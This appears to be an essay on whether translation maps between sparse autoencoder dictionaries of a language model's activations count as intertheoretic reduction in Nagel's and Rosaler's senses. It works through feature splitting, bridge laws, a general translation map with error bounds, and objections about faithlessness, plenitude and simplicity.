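# Whether translation between neural network decompositions amounts to intertheoretic reduction

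## What is being translated, and what does it mean to reduce one theory to another?

A language model converts each piece of text into long lists of numbers, its activations, and computes its predictions from them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer these computations, usually start by decomposing each list into a combination of simpler parts that a person can name. One network allows many decompositions with different parts, so researchers also build maps that match the parts of one decomposition to the parts of another. Philosophers of science have long studied a relation that looks similar, the reduction of one scientific theory to another. Their standard example is the reduction of thermodynamics to the mechanics of molecules. They developed their accounts with physics in mind, so anyone who asks whether a map between decompositions amounts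 to a reduction has to extend those accounts to neural networks.

For example, in 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues found a unit in one decomposition of a small language model that responded to base64 text, which represents binary data in ordinary characters. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) recount in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that a larger decomposition had three units for base64 text: one for letters, one for digits, and one for strings that encode ASCII characters. It is easy to map the three narrow units to the broad one, but much less clear what the mapping shows. The broad unit may be nothing over and above the three narrow ones, the units may merely respond to the same text, or both decompositions may have picked up something in the network that is identical to neither.

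The answer matters in practice because Leask and colleagues doubt that any one size of decomposition suits every purpose, and they advise researchers to choose the size to fit the task. If researchers follow that advice, they will describe findings about a single network in several vocabularies and will have to work out which findings carry over from one to another.

### Activations, sparse autoencoders and dictionaries

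The activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of activations at one place in a network while it processes one token (a word or part of a word). In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often use, this vector has 768 entries at each layer. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so an entry often doesn't track just one property of the text.

A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set it out with an additive model,

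$$\mathbf{h} = \sum_i f_i \mathbf{w}_i ,$$

in which $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation vector, $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, and $f_i$ is the value of that feature on the current input. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions. With more features than that, some directions overlap, and an attempt to read off one feature picks up interference from others. If only a few features are present at a time, the interference is rare, and there is some hope of working back from $\mathbf{h}$ to the $f_i$. In a toy model the experimenter chooses the features. In a trained network nobody knows them in advance, and researchers have to estimate them.

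A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one widely used estimator. It is a small network, separate from the language model, that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few active units out of many. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b}' .$$

The encoder multiplies the activation vector by a matrix $\mathbf{W}$, adds a bias $\mathbf{b}$, and applies a function $\sigma$ that permits no negative values and sets most of the $m$ results to zero. The decoder multiplies each surviving value $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ by a fixed direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, and adds the products and a second bias $\mathbf{b}'$ to get the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss small over a large body of text:

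$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})) .$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other term is a sparsity penalty, in which $S$ grows as more latents are active or as their values rise, and a common choice for $S$ is the sum of the $f_i$. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest values.

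A *latent* is an activation function $f_i$ over inputs together with its direction $\mathbf{d}_i$. The full set of latents is a *dictionary*, and their number $m$ is its *width*. The word *feature* is best kept for a property of the network's representations that a latent may or may not capture. Shi and colleagues' warning that an SAE can score well on the usual evaluations while splitting one feature of the network into several latents makes sense only if features and latents are different things.

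The loss has no term for meaning, for what the language model later does with the activations, or for agreement with any other dictionary, so if two dictionaries match, their designers did not build the match in.

### Why dictionaries of the same activations differ

Width has the most visible effect. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with the same penalty coefficient and widths from 768 to 98,304. The average number of active latents was about 35 in the narrowest and between 39 and 44 in the rest, while the mean squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14. The wide dictionaries therefore reconstruct the activations better with a similar number of active latents, and each latent can be more specialised. Some of the additional latents also cover things that the narrow dictionary misses. The dictionary of width 1,536 has a latent for the phrase "make sure"; the one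 of width 768 has nothing like it, and its average error rises from 2.70 to 3.29 on the inputs where the "make sure" latent fires. On the same inputs, the wider dictionary's error rises only from 2.23 to 2.52.

Changing the sparsity level changes which latents are useful. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might contain six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and would need two of them to reconstruct a blue square. A larger one might contain nine, one for each coloured shape, and would need only one. A penalty that sums the activations favours the larger dictionary. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular unit vectors, each present with strength 1, the penalty for using both latents is 2. A single unit vector halfway between them reconstructs the same vector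 with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. A network that represents colour and shape entirely separately could therefore still yield a dictionary of coloured shapes.

The random seed is the third source of variation. Training starts from random weights, and the loss has no single minimum that every run must reach, so two runs with identical settings can end with different dictionaries. Shi and colleagues list seed instability among the documented failures of these methods. They also report a finding by Korznikov and colleagues that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, which makes a good score weak evidence that a dictionary's directions are the network's own.

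Three patterns recur when researchers lay two dictionaries side by side.

- *Feature splitting*: one broad latent in a dictionary corresponds to several narrower latents in another, as the base64 latent does to the latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII.
- *Composition*: one latent corresponds to a combination of several latents in another dictionary, as "blue square" does to "blue" and "square".
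- *Absorption*: a general latent fails to fire on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent has taken over its contribution there, as when a latent for words that begin with S stays off for "short" because a latent for the word "short" already adds the begins-with-S direction.

Splitting and composition can both describe the same pair of dictionaries. In the example, the larger dictionary splits the latent "blue" into "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle", each of which also composes a colour with a shape. Absorption makes translation harder because it leaves exceptions in a latent that its description omits. The begins-with-S latent, for example, looks general until someone tests it on a word it misses.

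To match latents, researchers most often compare directions. The cosine between direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ in one dictionary and $\mathbf{d}'_j$ in the other,

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}'_j) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}'_j}{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert\, \lVert \mathbf{d}'_j \rVert} ,$$

is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The comparison needs no preliminary alignment, since both sets of directions lie in the activation space of the same network. For each latent in the wider dictionary, Leask and colleagues take the highest cosine it has with any latent in the narrower one, and they count the latent as new if that value falls below a threshold. They set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 Small and at 0.4 for SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, after exploratory analysis. By this test 657 of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 dictionary have no counterpart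 in the dictionary half its width.

The example of colours and shapes shows how much the test's result depends on the threshold. Under the assumptions above, "blue square" has a cosine of about 0.707 with both "blue" and "square", so it just passes the 0.7 threshold and matches both. Adding a third perpendicular property, such as "large", lowers the cosine with each part to about 0.577. The test would then count "large blue square" as new, even though three latents in the narrower dictionary can together reconstruct it perfectly.

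Matching by cosine is one kind of *translation map*, which here means any rule that converts a description in one dictionary into a description in another. A map can be a list of pairs, a many-to-one assignment like the base64 arrows, or a formula that computes one latent's activation from several others.

### Nagel's model of reduction

Most philosophical discussion of reduction starts from the account in chapter 11 of Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961). For Nagel, a reduction is a kind of explanation in which one theory, the "primary science", explains the laws of another, the "secondary science".

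Some reductions are homogeneous, meaning that every descriptive term in the secondary laws already occurs, with roughly the same meaning, in the primary science. Galileo's laws for falling bodies on earth became part of Newtonian mechanics in this way, since a falling stone can be described with the concepts already used to describe a planet. Nagel thought such cases posed no special logical puzzle. He was interested in inhomogeneous reductions, which he called "heterogeneous", where the secondary science has terms that the primary science lacks. The term "temperature", for example, occurs in thermodynamics but not in the postulates of mechanics. Apart from some trivial exceptions, the conclusion of a valid deduction cannot contain a term that is missing from its premises, so a law about temperature cannot follow from mechanics alone.

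Nagel sets two formal conditions for reduction. *Connectability* requires additional assumptions that link each term the primary science lacks to terms it has. Later writers call these assumptions bridge laws. *Derivability* requires that all the laws of the secondary science follow logically from the primary science together with these assumptions.

His own example is the gas law. Filled in a little, the derivation begins with $N$ molecules of mass $m$ in a cubic box of side $L$ and volume $V$. They are tiny, perfectly elastic, and interact only by collision. A molecule that hits a wall with velocity component $v_x$ rebounds and gives the wall momentum $2mv_x$. It comes back after a time $2L/v_x$, so it exerts an average force of $mv_x^2/L$ on the wall, and a pressure of $mv_x^2/V$. To get the total pressure $p$, sum over all the molecules and assume that they favour no direction of motion,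 so that the average of $v_x^2$ is a third of the average of $v^2$. With $\langle E\rangle = \tfrac{1}{2}m\langle v^2\rangle$ for the mean kinetic energy of a molecule, the result is

$$pV = \tfrac{2}{3} N \langle E\rangle .$$

Everything so far is mechanics plus a statistical assumption, and temperature has not appeared. Now add the bridge law

$$\langle E\rangle = \tfrac{3}{2} kT ,$$

where $T$ is absolute temperature and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Substitution gives

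$$pV = \tfrac{2}{3} N \cdot \tfrac{3}{2} kT = NkT ,$$

which is the ideal gas law of thermodynamics. The bridge law meets the condition of connectability, and the substitution completes the derivation.

Nagel points out that connectability does not in general secure derivability. If the link runs only one way ("whenever B, then A"), we cannot replace A by B in the secondary laws. Even a two-way link only lets us rewrite a secondary law in the primary vocabulary. The rewritten law may still not follow from the primary theory, in which case we have to add it as a new postulate that explains almost nothing. In the gas case, the rewritten law is $pV = \tfrac{2}{3}N\langle E\rangle$, which already follows from mechanics. Similarly, a translation map between neural network decompositions is at best a set of bridge laws. We can use it to restate a generalisation about the base64 latent in terms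 of the three narrow latents, but we would still need to derive the restated generalisation.

The equations do not determine which theory is more basic either. Theo Kuipers, a philosopher at the University of Groningen, objects that the standard treatment's temperature postulate also permits "reduction" in the opposite direction. He is right about the algebra, since replacing $kT$ with $\tfrac{2}{3}\langle E\rangle$ in $pV = NkT$ gives the mechanical equation.

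It can also be unclear how many bridge laws a derivation uses. Nagel saw firm grounds for treating "pressure" as the same term in thermodynamics and in mechanics. Frigg (2008), in *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics*, treats the association of pressure with momentum transfer as having the character of a bridge law, and asks what justifies it. A similar doubt applies to dictionaries. Their latents are directions in one shared space, so their vocabularies may look more alike than they are.

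Nagel added nonformal conditions because anyone can derive a law from premises invented for the purpose. The primary theory must have independent evidence, and the reduction must connect laws that had seemed unrelated or lead to new ones. Nagel thought most physicists would be unimpressed if kinetic theory yielded only the gas law, because the temperature postulate would then be an *ad hoc* assumption supported only by the law it helped to derive. A translation map has much the same weakness if a researcher fits it to one pair of dictionaries and never tests it on anything else.

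Nagel's model has had many critics. Kenneth Schaffner revised it so that a corrected version of the old theory follows from the primary one, and philosophers still dispute whether bridge laws must state identities or may state correlations. Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, defend the model as the right analysis of reduction between theories. They argue that its alleged difficulties either disappear on inspection or are substantive philosophical questions that don't refute it.

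### Three verdicts on a translation map

Suppose a researcher using the larger dictionary switches off the three narrow base64 latents and finds that the model gets worse at predicting the next characters of an encoded string. A colleague has only the smaller dictionary, with its single base64 latent, and a map between the two dictionaries. How much the colleague can conclude from this result depends on what the map has established.

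If the translation has established a *reduction*, the laws of the broad latent follow from those of the narrow ones, so the colleague can conclude without running the experiment that switching off the broad latent will do corresponding damage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics*, the greatest advantage of treating reduction as deduction is that deduction preserves truth, so anyone who accepts the reducing theory, the bridge laws and the auxiliary assumptions must also accept the reduced theory. After a reduction, evidence for the reducing theory may also confirm the reduced one, according to a Bayesian argument by Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues that Tešić discusses in *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction*. The inference is weaker in reverse, because a fact about the broad latent need not reveal which of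 the three narrow latents is responsible for it.

*Mere correlation* supports far fewer inferences. The colleague can expect the broad latent to fire where the narrow ones do, on text similar to that used to build the map. The result of the switching-off experiment does not carry over, because two latents can fire on the same tokens but add different directions to the reconstruction, with different effects on the output. A two-way bridge law can still be true in this case, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, contingent co-occurrence is not enough for reduction, even though it is enough to make some biconditionals true.

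On the remaining verdict, *shared structure*, the dictionaries agree because both respond to something in the network outside them both, such as a single feature for encoded data. Nagel's discussion of thermometers contains a physical parallel. Mercury expands with a body's temperature and a thermocouple's current changes with it, so their readings agree, yet no one would reduce the mercury column to the thermocouple. Inference can then run in both directions, because a finding in either dictionary is evidence about the common source, and therefore about what to expect in the other dictionary. But this holds only for findings about the source. If one dictionary has three base64 latents where the other has one, the difference may be an effect of width, and it would be a mistake to read it as a fact about the network.

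These verdicts are compatible. A reduction would imply a correlation, at least within the range where the bridge laws hold, and a common source would also produce one. A researcher should therefore expect high cosines and many latents that fire together under all three. Distinguishing them requires other evidence: a derivation of one dictionary's generalisations from the other's, interventions on matched latents, or a test for the supposed common feature that relies on neither dictionary.

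## Is a dictionary a theory, and which of two dictionaries would reduce the other?

Nagel derives the gas law from other laws, but it isn't obvious that a dictionary contains any laws. A list of latents looks more like the vocabulary of a theory than like a theory.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles. Researchers don't see either directly, but posit them to explain behaviour they can see. If the comparison is right, latents supply theoretical terms, and the theory consists of the claims researchers make with those terms about reconstruction, co-activation, the removal of latents, and circuits.

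### Four kinds of claim that could serve as laws

Let $A$ and $B$ be two dictionaries for the same layer of one network, and suppose someone wants to reduce $A$ to $B$. Each latent of $A$ has a direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ and an activation $a_j$ on an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$. Each latent of $B$ likewise has a direction $\mathbf{e}_k$ and an activation $z_k$. A dictionary's *code* for $\mathbf{x}$ is the full list of its activations on $\mathbf{x}$. The two dictionaries reconstruct $\mathbf{x}$ as $R_A(\mathbf{x})$ and $R_B(\mathbf{x})$.

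The reconstruction claim for $B$ is that $\lVert \mathbf{x} - R_B(\mathbf{x}) \rVert \le \varepsilon_B$ on ordinary text, with only a few latents active. To derive a similar claim for $A$, a researcher needs to know how well $A$ rebuilds the vectors that $B$ produces. Suppose its error on them is at most $\delta$, and suppose that a small change in the input of $R_A$ changes its output by at most $L$ times as much. By the triangle inequality,

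$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - R_A(\mathbf{x}) \rVert \le \lVert \mathbf{x} - R_B(\mathbf{x}) \rVert + \lVert R_B(\mathbf{x}) - R_A(R_B(\mathbf{x})) \rVert + \lVert R_A(R_B(\mathbf{x})) - R_A(\mathbf{x}) \rVert \le \varepsilon_B + \delta + L\varepsilon_B .$$

This is a real derivation, but it establishes almost nothing about individual latents. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, if two features have perpendicular directions and are always present at equal strength, a dictionary with one latent for each reconstructs the activations perfectly, but so does a dictionary with a single latent halfway between them. In the two-latent dictionary, the latents fire identically even though their cosine is zero. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same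 Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, even under exact reconstruction, two latents can have the same direction and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together.

Regularities of co-activation concern individual latents more directly. A researcher might record the average product $\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]$ for two latents of $A$ and find that it is high. If every activation in $A$ is a weighted sum of activations in $B$, so that $a_i = \sum_k m_{ik} z_k$, the derivation is one line:

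$$\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j] = \sum_k \sum_l m_{ik}\, m_{jl}\, \mathbb{E}[z_k z_l] .$$

The pairwise averages in $B$ then determine those in $A$. If the rule connecting the dictionaries isn't linear, pairwise averages are generally not enough, and the researcher needs the joint distribution of $B$'s activations. It is also doubtful whether these regularities count as laws. Suvorikova and colleagues note that the same trained dictionaries may distribute their activation energy, the mean squared activation of each latent, differently in different contexts. A regularity that holds in legal text may fail in code, and then it looks more like a fact about the corpus than about the network.

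Claims about removal are better candidates, since they concern what would happen if someone intervened. Let $F$ stand for the rest of the network, which turns the activation vector into an output. Suvorikova and colleagues define the effect of removing latent $j$ on an input as

$$F(\mathbf{x} - a_j \mathbf{d}_j) - F(\mathbf{x}) ,$$

and causal similarity compares latents by these effects. Now suppose that the contribution of latent $j$ equals the summed contributions of a group $K$ of latents in $B$, so that $a_j \mathbf{d}_j = \sum_{k \in K} z_k \mathbf{e}_k$. Removing the latent from $A$ then subtracts the same vector as removing the whole group from $B$, and the two removals must have the same effect. But the researcher can't get that effect by adding up the effects of removing the members of $K$ one at a time, unless $F$ is a linear map plus a constant. The laws of $B$ would have to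 cover joint removals. They would also have to include $F$, which neither dictionary describes, so the derivation borrows a premise from the network itself.

A circuit graph links latents at one place in a network to latents at another. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) builds such graphs with a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates part of the model's computation, and uses one SAE to interpret what the transcoder reads and another to interpret what it writes. The method distinguishes the links a transcoder latent could use from those in use on a given input. The possible links are fairly easy to translate between dictionaries. If the strength of a link is the dot product of a read vector $\mathbf{r}$ with a latent's direction $\mathbf{d}_j$, and $\mathbf{d}_j = \sum_k m_k \mathbf{e}_k$, where the $\mathbf{e}_k$ are directions in the other dictionary,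 then $\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d}_j = \sum_k m_k\, \mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{e}_k$. The links in use also depend on which latents fire, so translating them requires the activations too.

A causal reading of the graph also requires the translation to respect interventions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats an interpretation of a circuit as a map from its fine-grained variables to coarser ones. Intervening on the circuit and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding intervention on the coarse model. For two dictionaries, this condition applies at both ends of every link in the graph, so a map at a single layer cannot establish it.

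A dictionary is a theory only when it comes with claims, such as how well it reconstructs activations, what happens when a latent is removed, or how latents form circuits. Whether a translation map amounts to a reduction depends on which of these claims one wants to derive. Deriving the reconstruction claim is easy and does little to show that one dictionary reduces the other. Deriving the claims about removals and circuits would be much more convincing, but it requires premises about the latents' directions and the rest of the network, which a list of matched latents doesn't include.

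### From sentences to state spaces

Nagel's model treats a theory as a set of sentences. Butterfield and Gomes (2020), in *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction*, take its formal core to be *definitional extension*. Theory $T_t$ is a definitional extension of theory $T_b$ if one can add a definition of each term of $T_t$ to $T_b$ and then deduce every sentence of $T_t$. A definition of a predicate $F$ has the form

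$$\forall x\,[F(x) \equiv \Phi(x)] ,$$

where $\Phi$ contains only vocabulary of $T_b$. It need not preserve what $F$ meant before. It only has to pick out the right things in the domain at hand.

This format is awkward for latents. "Latent $j$ is active if and only if one of these three latents is active" has the right form, but it doesn't distinguish an activation of 0.1 from one of 10. To keep the strengths, the definition has to become an equation between numbers, and it is then more natural to speak of a map from codes to codes.

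On the rival, semantic view, a theory is a collection of models, and reduction is a relation between models. Butterfield and Gomes agree with philosophers who see no material difference between the two views. For dictionaries, the choice is mostly a matter of convenience, but the semantic view has an advantage because Joshua Rosaler, a philosopher of physics, has used it to develop an account of reduction that suits functions and approximations.

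Rosaler (2018), in *The Geometry of Reduction*, considers two models of a single physical system. Each has a space of possible states and an equation that moves the state along. A *bridge function* $\beta$ takes each low-level state to a high-level state. A ball's molecules, for instance, have positions from which one can compute the ball's centre of mass. The high-level model reduces to the low-level one if the dynamics approximately commute with $\beta$:

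$$\bigl| \phi_h^{\tau}(\beta(s)) - \beta(\phi_l^{\tau}(s)) \bigr| < 2\delta_{\text{emp}} ,$$

where $\phi_h^{\tau}$ and $\phi_l^{\tau}$ carry a high-level and a low-level state forward by an amount $\tau$. In words, translating a state and then letting it evolve by the high-level rules must give nearly the same result as letting it evolve by the low-level rules and then translating. The margin $\delta_{\text{emp}}$ is the error with which the high-level model is known to track the real system. It appears doubled because two descriptions that each lie within $\delta_{\text{emp}}$ of the truth can lie up to $2\delta_{\text{emp}}$ apart.

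The condition holds only on a restricted domain of low-level states and only while the high-level model works. One of Rosaler's examples is a proton in an electromagnetic field. The bridge function takes the proton's quantum state to its expected position and momentum. Schrödinger's equation implies that these two quantities approximately obey the classical equations of motion while the wave packet is narrow. Once the packet spreads, they no longer do, and the reduction fails for those states.

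| Ingredient | Classical proton reduced to quantum proton | Dictionary $A$ reduced to dictionary $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level state | Quantum state | Code in $B$ |
| High-level state | Position and momentum | Code in $A$ |
| Bridge | Expected position and momentum | Translation map from $B$'s codes to $A$'s codes |
| Domain | Narrow wave packets | Inputs that $B$ reconstructs well |
| Margin | Twice the classical model's error | Sum of the two reconstruction errors |
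| What must commute with the bridge | Evolution in time | Interventions, or the passage to a later layer |

The proposals in the right-hand column extend Rosaler's account beyond what he discusses, and the last row is the most disputable. An SAE at one layer has no equation of motion. Rosaler mentions that his account could cover models without dynamics, such as the ideal gas, but he doesn't work this out. Interventions are a reasonable substitute for dynamics. If we set the three narrow base64 latents to zero in $B$ and then translate, we should get the same code as if we translate first and then set the broad latent to zero in $A$, leaving every other latent of $A$ unchanged.

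Bridge functions also explain why one dictionary can reduce to another without agreeing with it everywhere. Rosaler requires a local fit of known accuracy, whereas a strict definitional extension must recover every sentence exactly. Butterfield and Gomes stress that Nagel accepted approximate reductions, so the two accounts are closer than they first appear.

### A translation that always exists

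Once translation is a map between codes, it turns out that one is always available. Decode with $B$ to get an approximate activation vector, then encode that vector with $A$:

$$T(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{f}_A(\mathbf{D}_B \mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_B) ,$$

where $\mathbf{D}_B$ is the matrix whose columns are the directions $\mathbf{e}_k$, $\mathbf{b}_B$ is the decoder's bias, and $\mathbf{f}_A$ is $A$'s encoder. The error bound below is an elementary new derivation rather than a result from the SAE literature.

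Suppose that $A$ uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. Latent $j$ has an encoder row $\mathbf{w}_j$ and a bias $c_j$, so its activation on the true vector is $a_j = \max(0,\, \mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{x} + c_j)$. The translation computes the same expression with $R_B(\mathbf{x})$ in place of $\mathbf{x}$. Applying ReLU to two numbers never moves them further apart, and the biases cancel, so

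$$|T_j(\mathbf{z}) - a_j| \le |\mathbf{w}_j \cdot (R_B(\mathbf{x}) - \mathbf{x})| \le \lVert \mathbf{w}_j \rVert\, \lVert \mathbf{x} - R_B(\mathbf{x}) \rVert .$$

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The better $B$ reconstructs an activation vector, the more accurately it predicts every ReLU latent of every other dictionary for that layer.

How useful this bound is depends on the latent. If $\lVert \mathbf{w}_j \rVert$ is 1 and $B$'s error is 0.5, the translated activation is off by at most 0.5, which is accurate enough for a latent that typically fires at 10 but useless for one that fires at 0.3. The translation error comes close to the bound when $B$'s error points along $\mathbf{w}_j$, which we should expect when $B$ misses the property that latent $j$ responds to. The "make sure" latent, which the narrower GPT-2 dictionary lacked, is probably such a case.

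Many SAEs don't use ReLU. TopK encoders keep the $k$ largest values and set the rest to zero. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) describes SAEs with JumpReLU, a function that sets every value up to a positive threshold $\theta$ to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. Both functions are discontinuous, so no bound of the above form can hold for them. With $\theta = 1$, an input of 1.01 gives an activation of 1.01, while an input of 0.99 gives 0. With $k = 1$ and two latents at 1.00 and 0.99, an increase of 0.02 in the lower one switches the other off. However small $B$'s error is, it can switch a latent on or off if the latent is close enough to the cutoff.

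The ReLU bound still holds for latents that are far enough from switching on or off. A JumpReLU latent whose input is further than $\lVert \mathbf{w}_j \rVert \varepsilon_B$ from its threshold stays on the same side, and if it is on, its activation changes by no more than that amount. For TopK, let $M$ be the largest norm among the encoder rows. An active latent remains active if it exceeds the strongest excluded latent by more than $2M\varepsilon_B$, because each can change by at most $M\varepsilon_B$.

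There is evidence that latents near the cutoff matter in practice. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) tests TopK latents on rewrites that preserve a text's meaning and finds that some latents systematically drop out. These failures concentrate in rare features, and the margin near the cutoff predicts them. Rewriting a sentence perturbs the activations differently from reconstructing them, so the result doesn't measure how often $T$ fails, but it does suggest that small margins are common enough to cause trouble. A different training objective can remove the jumps. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes one and proves that, with the objective's adaptive weights held fixed, the best code under it changes by at most a constant times the change in the activation vector. A bound like the one for ReLU would then hold for that code, and for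 a trained encoder to the extent that its output comes close to it.

### Whether this makes reduction too cheap

$T$ exists for any pair of dictionaries, which is a reason to doubt that it is a reduction. The bound holds even if $A$ is an untrained SAE with a random encoder, provided it uses ReLU. All the information about $A$ enters through $\mathbf{f}_A$, and $B$ contributes only an approximate copy of the activation vector. The success of $T$ therefore shows that $B$ has preserved most of what was in the activations, but not whether $A$'s latents correspond to anything in $B$'s vocabulary.

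Research on causal abstraction, the study of when a network implements a given algorithm, has run into the same difficulty. The strict version, which *Parasite Features* (2026) calls constructive abstraction, requires a set of neurons for which the network and the algorithm give matching outputs under every intervention of a specified kind. Looser versions first pass the neurons through an alignment map. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a theorem that if any map is allowed, every network implements every algorithm, provided, roughly, that the network solves the task, is large enough, and loses little information between layers. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that alignment maps always exist, and reports experiments in which flexible maps recover algorithms even from networks that fail at the task. Finding a map is therefore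 evidence that a network implements an algorithm only if something limits which maps are allowed.

Nor does it help to object that $T$ merely shows that $A$'s code *depends* on $B$'s, without defining one in terms of the other. Butterfield and Gomes point out that for theories in first-order logic, a theorem of Evert Beth makes this kind of dependence equivalent to explicit definability. In any case $T$ is an explicit definition. Written out for one ReLU latent, it is

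$$T_j(\mathbf{z}) = \max\Bigl(0,\; \sum_k (\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{e}_k)\, z_k + \mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{b}_B + c_j \Bigr) .$$

If something is wrong with the definition, the problem is the kind of definition it is. Butterfield and Gomes group the usual complaints about definitions in a reduction into faithlessness, plenitude and scarcity.

A definition is *faithless* if it fails to capture the term it defines. One example comes from Paul Benacerraf's critique of definitions of numbers as sets. 1 is a member of 3 on John von Neumann's definition but not on Ernst Zermelo's, and arithmetic needs neither statement. $T$ overshoots similarly, because it assigns an activation in $A$ to every combination of $B$'s latents, including combinations that no text ever produces. It also undershoots, which is more serious for reduction, because the latent's direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ appears nowhere in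 $T$. Replacing all of $A$'s directions with random ones would leave $T$ unchanged but completely change the effects of removing $A$'s latents. $T$ can therefore carry over regularities of co-activation, but not claims about removal.

Butterfield and Gomes are willing to "allow a little Faithlessness", since scientific definitions rarely aim at synonymy. That tolerance covers the unused combinations but shouldn't extend to the missing direction, because the most important candidate laws don't follow without that direction.

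*Plenitude* means that there are many equally good definitions and no principled way to choose among them. If two latents of $B$ always fire with equal strength, then $2z_1$, $2z_2$ and $z_1 + z_2$ are equally accurate definitions of the same latent in $A$. The definitions give different results only when someone removes one of the two latents and leaves the other. Butterfield and Gomes suggest pruning the candidates or accepting the surplus, and they prefer cases where a theorem shows that the surplus is only a matter of convention, as when lengths are fixed only up to a choice of unit. Dictionaries have such conventions too, including the order of the latents and the option of doubling an activation while halving its direction vector. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes near to such a theorem. It proves that, under conditions that include small errors and directions that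 overlap little, the latents of two SAEs match one to one and the remaining differences between their codes shrink in proportion to the reconstruction error. The matching argument requires the two sets of latents to be the same size, so the theorem does not cover dictionaries of different widths, where most of the interesting translations are.

*Scarcity* is the lack of even one adequate definition. $T$ seems to rule this out only because, under $T$, a definition counts as available however large its error. If a narrow dictionary has lost the information that a latent in a wide dictionary responds to, no function of the narrow code can recover that information.

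A natural reply to the objection that bridge laws are too easy to construct is to require that they be simple and hold on new cases. Nagel had a simplicity condition, which Butterfield and Gomes paraphrase as requiring definitions to be reasonably short and conceptually unified. They concede that this is vague, but the formula for $T_j$ makes it fairly precise for ReLU latents. The definition has one weight, $\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{e}_k$, for every latent in $B$, or 98,304 weights for the widest of the GPT-2 dictionaries described earlier. One can test whether a shorter definition would suffice by keeping the largest few weights, setting the others to zero, and measuring how much accuracy is lost. If the broad base64 latent really corresponds to the three narrow ones, three weights should preserve nearly all the accuracy. For a random latent, a few weights should not be enough. In a space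 of 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$ with any given direction, so its weights will be small and spread over the whole dictionary.

Simplicity thus separates cases that the mere existence of a definition does not. But Butterfield and Gomes note that short definitions can have equally short rivals, as the three definitions in the example of plenitude show. A limit on length may also be too strict for a very general latent with hundreds of specialised counterparts.

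Requiring a map to work on new cases is a sensible test if the map was fitted to a sample of text, because it can then fail on other text. $T$ involves no fitting, and with ReLU it passes on any new text that $B$ reconstructs well, even when $A$ is random. An informative test of $T$ therefore needs a new kind of case, such as removing the three narrow latents from the network and comparing the effect with that of removing the broad one. Neither the definition of $T$ nor its error bound guarantees that the two effects will match.

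Butterfield and Gomes also suggest, following David Lewis, that bridge laws should be conclusions of arguments. The first step is to describe a term's role in a vocabulary that both sides understand, and the second is to find out independently what fills that role. In the standard example, we describe pain in everyday psychology by its typical causes and effects, neurophysiologists discover which brain state has them, and it follows that pain is that brain state. For latents, the shared vocabulary could be that of inputs and outputs. If the broad latent is the only thing in the layer that responds to base64 text and raises the probability of further base64 characters, and experiments with $B$ show that the three narrow latents jointly fill that role, then the bridge law follows and nobody has to choose it for convenience. The argument requires that only one thing fills the role, which is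 a strong assumption for latents, because several overlapping groups in $B$ may respond to the same text and have much the same effect.

### Which dictionary would be the reduced one

Even if a short bridge law holds and survives interventions, it is unclear which dictionary reduces to which. Reduction is normally asymmetric. Thermodynamics reduces to statistical mechanics, and nobody claims the reverse. But two dictionaries for one layer describe the same vectors, have the same mathematical form, and come from the same training procedure.

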